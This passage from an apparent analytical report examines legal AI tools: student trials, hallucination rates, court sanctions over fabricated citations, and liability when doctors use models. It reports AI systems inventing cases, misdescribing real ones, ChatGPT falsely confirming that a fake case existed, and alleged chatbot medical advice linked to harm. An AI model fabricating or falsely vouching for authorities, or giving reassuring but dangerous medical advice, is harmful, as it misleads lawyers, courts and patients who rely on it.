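Accounts of the trial give different numbers of participants. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* and Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, give 127 students, the figure for the March 2025 preprint. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the journal version. Clio, which owns Vincent, may have made a mistake, but the productivity figures also changed between versions, so the researchers may have reanalysed a slightly larger sample. The detailed results below come from the preprint.

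Graders who did not know which tool a student had used marked the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360 report these results:

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality (four of six assignments) | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved (five of six assignments) | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
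| Effect on accuracy | – | No clear gain, and a loss on one assignment | A gain only on the complaint analysis |
| Hallucinations in submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Vincent and o1-preview both improved the memo, the motion and the complaint analysis. Vincent also improved the client email, and o1-preview also improved the letter. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement.

### Better writing and accuracy

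Quality rose much more consistently than accuracy. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines overall quality as the average of the five marks, each on a scale of 1 to 7. Three of the five (organisation, clarity and professionalism) mostly measure presentation. If a student scored 4 on everything and a tool raised only those three marks by one point each, overall quality would rise from 4.0 to 4.6, or 15%, with no improvement in accuracy or analysis.

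vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes the researchers describing the AI-assisted work as more polished and largely free of typos. A supervising lawyer who treats clumsy writing as a sign of careless research would have less evidence to judge that work by.

The productivity figures also call for caution. The registration defines productivity as quality divided by minutes, and the preprint reports gains of up to 140% with o1-preview. Combining the largest average gain in quality with the largest average saving in time would give a gain of only 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72 = 1.78). The higher figure probably comes from averaging the students' individual ratios, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finished very quickly. A student who submitted the model's draft almost unread could score extremely well on this measure. Students also reported their own times, and the researchers registered the trial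 in December 2024, after it had ended.

### Deeper analysis and invented material

o1-preview improved the depth of students' legal analysis on three assignments, yet work done with it contained the most hallucinations. Both results could follow from how the model works. Extra computation can help a model identify more issues, weigh counterarguments and apply a rule to the facts, but it cannot supply a case that the model has not retrieved. A fuller analysis also needs more authorities to support it, and a model without a legal database has to produce them from patterns in its training data.

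The accuracy results fit this explanation, because o1-preview improved accuracy only when students analysed a single document they had been given. But the trial cannot isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent also ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and came with ready-made prompts.

The hallucination counts are also small. If all 127 students completed every assignment, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work, so the rates were roughly 1.6% without AI, 1.2% with Vincent and 4.3% with o1-preview. If o1-preview did not change the risk, a split at least as uneven as the observed 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. vLex, which then owned Vincent, announced that its tool hallucinated "even less than humans", but work done without AI contained only one more hallucination than work done with Vincent.

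These counts cover only the errors that students submitted. They do not show how many errors each tool produced or how many the students caught, so a low count could mean either that the tool was reliable or that students caught most of its errors.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which 60 students did four assignments with or without GPT-4 in summer 2023. GPT-4 changed average marks by +0.17, +0.24, +0.07 and −0.07 on a four-point scale, and cut the time taken by between 11.8% and 32.1%. On the assignments where it raised marks most, weaker students gained more than stronger ones.

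Schwarcz and colleagues say their larger quality gains contrast sharply with this result. The newer models were probably better, but the assignments and the grading scale also changed. In the GPT-4 trial, students correctly identified the assignments where the model helped most, but in the later trial they misjudged the tools' strengths. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent for quality, although o1-preview produced the larger quality gains and Vincent the largest time saving.

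### Taking the model away

Some lawyers worry that a student who lets a model summarise the law will not understand it. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026, with about 100 students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, describes four stages:

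1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo stating the rule they established. The topic was servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to a movable object when its owner sells it. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
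3. Everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's situation in a second memo, without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students who used Gemini in the first stage finished sooner and wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better. They also wrote better second memos without the model, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse.

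In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the advantage on the second memo clearly arose because Gemini had helped students understand the law. His evidence is that the advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so a better first memo could have helped them write a better second one without understanding the law any better. Controlling for the first memo's quality would remove the advantage in that case too.

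The closed-book questions measure understanding more directly. The researchers report that using AI early did not reduce comprehension, which is reassuring but a weaker result than an improvement. Six questions could also be too few to detect a modest loss.

The students had also used Gemini under good conditions. They had only five sources, and the researchers told them to read these, check the model's output against them and ask follow-up questions. The result is weak evidence about students who skip the reading, or about years of regular use, which Schwarcz considers the bigger risk.

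In the final stage, weaker memos often improved after revision with Gemini, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted small changes in wording that made their analysis less precise. For example, a student might write that a court "may" enforce a restriction against a buyer who knew about it, and the model might change "may" to "will". The new sentence reads better but misstates the law, and the student may miss the change because they already know what they meant.

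Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation, and part of the pattern may have nothing to do with Gemini. A memo's mark depends partly on luck, such as how generously the grader reads it. The highest-scoring memos will include more lucky ones, so on a second grading their marks would tend to fall and the lowest marks to rise. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change was luck, but every student used Gemini.

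### Invented and misdescribed authority

The two main errors a legal reader has to catch in a model's use of authority are citations to cases that do not exist and misdescriptions of real ones. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects examples of both from American court filings. One litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. In another filing, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a rule about proving defamation that does not appear in it.

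Searching a legal database will usually expose an invented case, but it would make a real case that has been misdescribed look more trustworthy. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) gives an example from Westlaw's AI research tool. The tool's answer cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has been returned part of the loan money. A lawyer who looked up *Robers* would find a genuine decision on that question, and a search for the phrase "any part of the property returned" would find it in the judgment. But the Court held the opposite, that the phrase refers to the property the banks lost and not to the collateral.

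In another answer, the tool relied on a trial court's ruling even though the Alaska Supreme Court had reversed it. Appeal judgments usually describe the ruling under review before deciding whether it was right, so a lawyer who stopped reading too soon could wrongly think the judgment confirmed the tool's answer. Even an accurate description of a source may not be enough, because whether the source supports a claim also depends on matters such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case (*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, 2026).

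The written rationale makes these errors harder to notice because it contains both the description of the case and the argument based on it. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study had a similar problem with genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

Clio acknowledges that RAG shifts the risk from fabricated authorities towards real ones that the tool has mischaracterised or overstated. It also says that linked citations let lawyers review the authority "often in seconds per claim". A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a case exists or a quotation is accurate, but not to read a judgment and work out what it decided.

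Automated checking does not yet remove the need to read. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its warnings were right, although some apparent false alarms may have been mistakes already in the original briefs.

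### How often research tools are wrong

The best evidence on the major commercial research tools is still the test in *Hallucination-Free?*, whose journal version appeared in 2025. The researchers fixed their questions and methods in advance. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) gives GPT-4's hallucination rate in the same test as 43%. The researchers counted invented cases and misdescribed ones, such as *Robers*, as hallucinations.

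LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports one possible reason for the gap between the two companies. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI 219, so Westlaw's contained more statements that could be false. If errors occur at a constant rate per word, shortening Westlaw's answers to 219 words would give:

**expected hallucination rate = 1 − (1 − 0.33)^(219 ÷ 350) = 22%**

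On that assumption, length explains about two thirds of the gap. A longer rationale can therefore be riskier even if each sentence is as reliable as before.

Clio fairly objects that the test questions were challenging and that routine drafting and summarising produce fewer errors, but lawyers often turn to research tools because a question is difficult. Someone who asked ten questions as hard as those in the test would have about an 84% chance of at least one hallucination at the 17% rate and a 98% chance at the 33% rate.

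LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the test predates both Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). Newer versions may well make fewer errors, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still cited the 17% to 33% range in October 2026. Errors have not disappeared, since a federal appeals court found some in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*.

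Vals AI's more recent *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT and three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about American law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained no incorrect elements. The four products scored between 78% and 81%, with ChatGPT at 80%. Alexi reports that a comparison group of lawyers scored 71%. These figures are encouraging, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent, and the test, from July 2025, is more than a year old.

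General chatbots have not become steadily more reliable at citing cases. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that matched no real case, or gave the wrong name for one, was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. These figures exclude real cases cited for the wrong proposition, so the full error rates must be higher.

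### Evidence from practising lawyers

All three trials used law students, and none compared a group given an answer with reasons to a group given the same answer without them. Students using Vincent or Gemini received research, reasoning and draft text together, while unaided students received none of these. The trials can therefore show that the combination helped, but not whether the written reasons helped anyone notice a mistake.

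In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review debt cases in which a court can rule for the creditor because the defendant never responded. The tool finds and verifies quotations from the case file before it writes a recommendation, then highlights them in the original documents, which should make the recommendation easier to check. Students who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who did not. Files average about 55 pages, so a reader can realistically compare the recommendation with all the evidence. The unaided students had neither the recommendations nor the quotations, so the gains could have come from either.

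In their LSAT experiment, Cohen and colleagues removed the model's reasons and changed nothing else. They found that the reasons helped, but their participants were university students answering self-contained questions. No published study appears to have done the same with practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues describe one test with four intellectual property lawyers, which found large time savings but did not measure accuracy. AI World describes a field study of 91 legal aid lawyers, which varied how much help the lawyers had in using AI but did not vary what the AI showed them.

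Practising lawyers might catch more errors than students because they know their field and would notice a surprising account of a leading case, but they may have much less time. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants spent an average of 14.1 minutes checking each debt case against the legal requirements, while the Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four.

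## Court sanctions for unchecked legal filings

No experimental trial has tested how well practising lawyers catch a model's errors, but courts have documented some of the lawyers' failures in detail. When a filing contains false citations, a judge can make the lawyers explain under oath who wrote it and who checked it. Their answers show how checking fails but not how often, because judges only ask after somebody has noticed a problem.

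### What a signature certifies

In American federal courts, the duty to check comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer can also break the rule after filing by continuing to defend an argument after learning that it has no basis. A court that finds a violation may punish the lawyer, but only as much as deterrence requires, and must normally hold the law firm jointly responsible.

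Rule 11 is much older than language models. In July 2024, the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, non-binding guidance on how lawyers' ethical duties apply when they use these tools. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's limits, protect clients' confidential information, and check output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Before filing, they should review the model's analysis as well as its citations, correct misstatements of law and misleading arguments, and add missing authorities. Senior lawyers should set policies and supervise the people who use the tools.

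Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, repeats an appeals court's statement that a legal claim does not violate Rule 11 merely because it is incorrect. A lawyer who misreads a real case may therefore do incompetent work and lose the argument without being sanctioned under the rule.

### Mata v. Avianca

Castel's order concerns a lawsuit by Roberto Mata, who said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. He then asked several times for supporting cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Like GPT-4V in the skin study, ChatGPT was given a conclusion and produced reasons for it.

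Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, read none of the cases. He checked the filing for "flow" and large grammatical errors, but checking for flow was unlikely to catch a language model's errors.

Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had already searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without success. He still compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca submitted them under oath. The *Varghese* excerpt included the names of real judges and a realistic citation, but its story changed from a claim over a man's death to a complaint by a passenger who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called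 its legal analysis "gibberish" and wrote that reading the opening passages would have exposed the excerpt as fake. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT's answer was that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to the judges named on the fake opinions. Because the court had started the sanctions proceedings itself, he could impose sanctions only if he found bad faith, not just carelessness. He found bad faith partly because LoDuca made no inquiry and falsely claimed to be on vacation, and because Schwartz did not disclose the failed search. He added that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

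### Lacey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Lacey's lawyers wanted documents that her insurer, State Farm, said were legally privileged. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle the dispute. One of Lacey's lawyers, at the firm Ellis George, used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, which also represented her. The K&L Gates lawyers put the material into the brief. They did not know that it came from AI tools and did not ask, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

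Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the brief's authorities and looked them up to learn more. The brief attributed one long quotation, which strongly supported Lacey's position, to *National Steel Products*, a real California decision. Wilner could not find the quoted text in the decision. He wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

In several of the experiments, convincing reasons made people more willing to accept an answer. In this case, they made an expert want to read further, and he had the sources available. A busier judge who was just as persuaded might have copied the quotation without checking it.

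Wilner told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of the authorities. Later that day they sent a new version, with a note thanking him for catching the mistakes. The new version omitted those two citations but contained about half a dozen other errors. The lawyers did not tell him how the mistakes he had caught got there, and they may not have asked. Wilner considered this resubmission perhaps the worst part of the affair.

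He struck the briefs, refused Lacey the documents she had sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 was for his own work on the problem and $5,000 went towards the other side's legal fees. He did not penalize any individual lawyer, calling the episode a "collective debacle" and accepting their apologies.

### Johnson v. Dunn

Lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), written by Judge Anna Manasco, describes how five false citations got into two of their motions. William Cranford drafted both. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them, which broke the firm's policy. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions.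 William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name was on both motions, left one unread and scanned the other, mainly for its facts and headings, approving it within about 15 minutes.

The prisoner's lawyers spotted the false citations, and the three Butler Snow lawyers admitted what had happened one working day after the judge demanded an explanation. The citations were meant to support routine points, such as that a deposition can go ahead while other disputes about evidence continue. Reeves already believed these points and wanted cases to cite for them. The firm later cited real cases for the same points in corrected motions, which showed that he was right about the law.

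Judge Manasco refused to reduce the penalty for this, which she called "a stroke of pure luck". She warned that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusions. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case, and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case.

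She did not fine them, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." This inference is weak because the number of cases also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how hard others look for errors. If ten times as many filings relied on AI and each was half as likely to contain a fake case, there would still be five times as many filings with fake cases. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether such sanctions go too far and argues for a calibrated approach.

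Still, the fines may well have been too small. Apart from the payment in *Lacey*, those that Manasco listed ran from $500 to $5,000. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each of 27 citations, or four and a half hours in all, and values that time at $300 an hour. A lawyer who thought only about money would check when:

**chance of discovery × penalty > cost of checking ($1,350)**

The chance of discovery would have to exceed 27% with a $5,000 fine, but only about 4% with a $31,100 penalty. Real lawyers also worry about their reputations and can often bill clients for checking, so the fine is only part of the incentive. The three Alabama lawyers did not open a single case, even though they had clear warnings, a written policy and good research databases.

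### Ayinde v Haringey

The English case began with a homeless man's claim that Haringey council should house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when the word in the Act is "may". The law centre that had hired her did not normally check barristers' citations.

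The council's solicitor noticed both problems. Using the barrister's draft with minor changes, the law centre replied that the false citations were "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

A higher-level panel then dealt with the case in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025). The barrister denied using AI for her research but accepted that she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results. The panel concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. Either was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. The panel decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered, but it referred her to her regulator. It also referred the solicitor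 in charge at the law centre. It cleared the paralegal, who had repeatedly asked the barrister for copies of the cases and had followed instructions throughout.

The same judgment covers a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The panel referred that solicitor to the regulator too. Sharp writes that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did it, just as they must check a trainee's work.

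### How courts divide the blame

The table compares what happened to each person or organisation in the four main cases.

| | *Mata* | *Lacey* | *Johnson* | *Ayinde* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Opponent | Special master | Opponent | Opponent |
| Lawyer who supplied the false material | Shared a $5,000 fine | No personal penalty | Removed and reprimanded | Paid £2,000, referred to regulator |
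| Colleague who relied on it | Shared the fine | No personal penalty | Removed and reprimanded | Paralegal cleared |
| Supervisor | – | – | Removed and reprimanded | Referred to regulator |
| Firm or law centre | Shared the fine | Two firms paid $31,100 | Cleared | Paid £2,000 |
| Client | No penalty | Lost the documents sought | No penalty, but needed new lawyers | No penalty |

Most of the lawyers who failed to check were relying on another person. LoDuca trusted an old colleague, K&L Gates trusted another firm, Cranford trusted a partner, and the law centre trusted its barrister. Cranford, Lunsford and the K&L Gates lawyers did not know that the material came from AI, so their failure was not quite automation bias. A rule requiring lawyers to check AI output would not have prompted any of them to act, but they still had a general duty to check what they sign, and the judges enforced it.

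Lawyers who did not work on a filing can still be sanctioned if they let someone else sign it for them. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge fined lawyers who had never seen the motions but had let a colleague sign for them. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* quotes the judge's advice to make a reasonable inquiry before signing or letting someone else sign. Manasco, by contrast, cleared two other Butler Snow lawyers whose names appeared on motions they had not worked on. One lawyer's name had been included by mistake, and nothing suggested that the other, a junior lawyer, had agreed to let his signature be used.

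Courts have been less consistent about local counsel, the lawyers who file documents in their own district for colleagues from elsewhere. Manasco cites *Versant Funding*, in which a Florida judge fined local counsel who had taken no part in drafting the document. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer, who was not fined, said that the document had arrived at the last minute but accepted responsibility. Accepting responsibility may have helped him more than the late arrival, which explains why he didn't check the document but is a poor excuse for filing it.

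Firms also fared differently, partly because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, which the Alabama lawyers had filed. Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires something close to bad faith. She found none by Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and paid for an outside investigation afterwards. If the same citations had appeared in an ordinary motion, Rule 11 would have made the firm jointly responsible unless its precautions counted as "exceptional circumstances". Wilner also relied on inherent power, among other authority, but he made the firms pay and did not penalize the individual lawyers.

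Lawyers who hide or minimise a problem tend to make it worse, as in *Mata* and *Ayinde*. In July 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to explain two non-existent opinions and at least five invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer said only that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions". Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that the judges criticised this lack of candour, ordered the lawyer's side to pay related legal fees, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida state court took similar steps against a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. But prompt honesty does not guarantee leniency, since the Alabama lawyers confessed almost at once and still received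 one of the heavier penalties.

Clients can suffer even when the judge considers them blameless. Wilner wrote that Lacey was clearly not at fault but would bear the consequences of her lawyers' actions. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a settlement held up by sanctions over invented citations. Clients also risk losing the lawsuit. Castel warned that he would dismiss Mata's claim if LoDuca did not produce copies of the cases.

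### Errors that courts rarely count

The judges in the July 2026 appeal cited a tracker of more than 1,000 court decisions on AI hallucinations. That count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. A case enters such a list only if somebody notices the error and a judge writes about it, so the list misses errors that lawyers quietly correct and those that nobody finds. It may also include errors that AI did not cause. The appeal judges only suspected AI, and said they expected accurate work whether a machine or the lawyer had invented the cases.

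Opponents found the errors in three of the four main cases. They have a strong incentive to look, and they can easily show that a cited case cannot be found. This check would be much weaker if the opponents' lawyers also relied on AI and did not look up the citations.

Misdescribed cases, the other main kind of legal error, get much less attention than invented ones. Nearly all the real cases in Mata's filing also failed to support the points Schwartz cited them for. Castel mentions this in a footnote, and his main analysis concerns the invented cases. In *Lacey*, as many as seven of the roughly nine faulty citations may have pointed to real authorities. Wilner learned the full extent of the problem only after he demanded an explanation and the lawyers gave him the AI outline.

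A lawyer can also defend a bad reading of a real source, but has no such defence for an invented one. When the council pointed out that the Housing Act uses the word "may", Ayinde's side replied that the word did not give the council a broad discretion. The argument was poor, but lawyers make arguments like it every day, and nobody could have made one for the five missing cases.

Sanctions therefore depend more on how well a filing was checked than on whether its conclusion is correct. The Alabama lawyers stated the law correctly but cited fake cases, and they were removed from the lawsuit. Someone who misstates the law and cites real cases that do not support the argument will often just lose it, and the judge may never learn that a model wrote it. This approach makes sense for enforcing honesty, but it leaves the sanctions record with few examples of the errors that a plausible rationale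 hides best.

The investigation that Butler Snow paid for is a rare attempt to look for both kinds of error. A team of 28 lawyers from another firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving the Alabama lawyers. They found no more invented cases, and no real cases that were irrelevant to the point. This result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12% (3 ÷ 2,400), if the citations are treated as independent. It is reassuring about those lawyers' other work, but it provides little evidence about AI, since they said they had not otherwise used public chatbots to find citations for court. The test was also fairly lenient, because a case can be relevant to a point without supporting it, as *Robers* was in the Westlaw example.

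### Malpractice claims

Sanctions mainly protect the court and the opposing side. A client who wants compensation usually has to sue for malpractice, called professional negligence in England. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, warns in its guidance that careless use of language models could lead to such claims, and Sharp quotes the warning. None of the four main rulings decides a malpractice claim.

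A client who sues the lawyer has to prove a loss as well as carelessness. After a failed lawsuit, this usually means showing that competent work would have produced a better result. Mata would struggle, because Castel dismissed his claim in a separate ruling for being too late, and Mata would need to show that a genuine argument could have saved it. Ayinde may also find a loss hard to prove, because he had accommodation before the first sanctions hearing. Lacey may have the strongest case, since she lost a request for documents as a direct result of the false citations. But she would still have to show that she would otherwise have obtained the documents and that they would have improved her claim against State Farm.

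Claims about bad reasoning may be more likely to arise from legal advice that never reaches a court. Suppose a lawyer uses a model to advise a landlord that a tenant must give six months' notice. The memo cites a real judgment, but the lease in that case was worded differently. No opponent or judge reads the memo, so nobody notices the mistake until the tenant leaves on one month's notice and the landlord goes five months without rent. This loss is much easier to trace to the advice than a defeat in court would be.

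The main question in the dispute would then be whether a reasonably careful lawyer would have noticed the different wording. A lawyer who had compared the judgment with the lease and made a reasonable mistake might have a defence to the claim. It would be much harder to justify the advice if the lawyer had read only the model's account of the judgment, however convincing that account was.

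## Who is blamed when a doctor follows or overrides a model

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, that the patient suffered harm, and that the substandard work caused it. Doctors nearly always owe a duty to the people they treat, so most disputes concern the standard of care and causation. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself, because a competent doctor can make a reasonable mistake.

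A model's written rationale can become evidence about the standard of care, because it records what the doctor had read before deciding. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and a model suggests a strained muscle. The rationale is that the pain gets worse when he moves and both heart tracings were normal, but the second tracing was abnormal. The doctor sends him home and he has a heart attack. His lawyer can compare the rationale with the chart and argue that a minute's check would have exposed the false statement. The patient would still have to show that earlier treatment would have reduced the damage.

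The same document could also help the doctor. If both tracings really were normal, and the model had missed a blood result in a system the doctor could not open, the rationale would show a sensible argument, consistent with everything the doctor could see. But a doctor could check some errors against the chart, such as the unreported symptoms in GPT-3.5's explanations of the Russian medical records.

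### What has reached the courts

No public malpractice case appears to have tested these arguments, and there seems to be no public case, decided or pending, against a doctor over a language model's diagnosis or treatment advice. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that as of September 2026 there were also no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, the tools that draft a doctor's notes of a visit. The article quotes Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, who adds that "that doesn't mean there are zero". Some claims may have settled privately, and many patients would not know that their doctor had consulted a model.

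Patients or their families have filed most of the public lawsuits over medical advice from language models, and the defendant is the developer. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in California in July 2026. Winters, a pastor, says ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a nervous system disorder, drew up a recovery plan, and repeatedly assured him that symptoms such as dizziness and a tender groin were not serious. He later had a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the plan. His claims include defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence.

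Two other suits make similar allegations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports one by the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about combining drugs. *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"; גואטה, 2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, describes another, by the parents of a 31-year-old engineer from Seattle. They say she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy drug and hiding this from her doctor. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. In all three cases the patient consulted the chatbot directly, so the suits will not establish what a doctor should have noticed.

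ArentFox Schiff argues that such suits still matter to clinicians, because those who "rubber stamp" a model's assessment without using their own judgement could face negligence claims. The firm bases this prediction on general principles, not on a ruling.

The nearest decided case concerns older software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer whose model gives reasons could make the same argument more forcefully, because the doctor could have checked those reasons.

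### What mock jurors do

Researchers have no verdicts to study, so they have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged a doctor less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected advice to give unusual care, even though that doctor then gave the standard treatment.

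Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a study closer to radiologists' work in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each story had five versions. The radiologist used no AI in one. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or did not learn how often the system made mistakes. According to AZmed, which sells radiology software, the study had 1,334 participants.

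In the brain-bleed story, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). If each participant judged one of the ten versions and the groups were equal, about 133 people judged each version. In that case, the rise to nearly three quarters is unlikely to be chance, but the fall to 50% easily could be. The study is therefore good evidence that people blame a radiologist more for overriding a correct warning, but weak evidence that they blame a radiologist less when the AI made the same mistake.

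AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with the system, but less so when they were told its error rates. This makes sense because a warning from a system that often raises false alarms is weaker evidence that the radiologist should have seen something.

A 2026 follow-up used the same brain-bleed story but varied the order of work. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* says that nearly 300 mock jurors took part in two groups. One group was told that the AI system flagged the scan first, and the radiologist then reviewed it and called it normal. The other was told that the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result. The second group was less inclined to hold the radiologist liable, although the radiologist had missed the bleed twice. These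 jurors may have taken the first reading as proof of independent judgement, or may have rewarded the extra effort. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also reduce liability when the AI system misses the abnormality.

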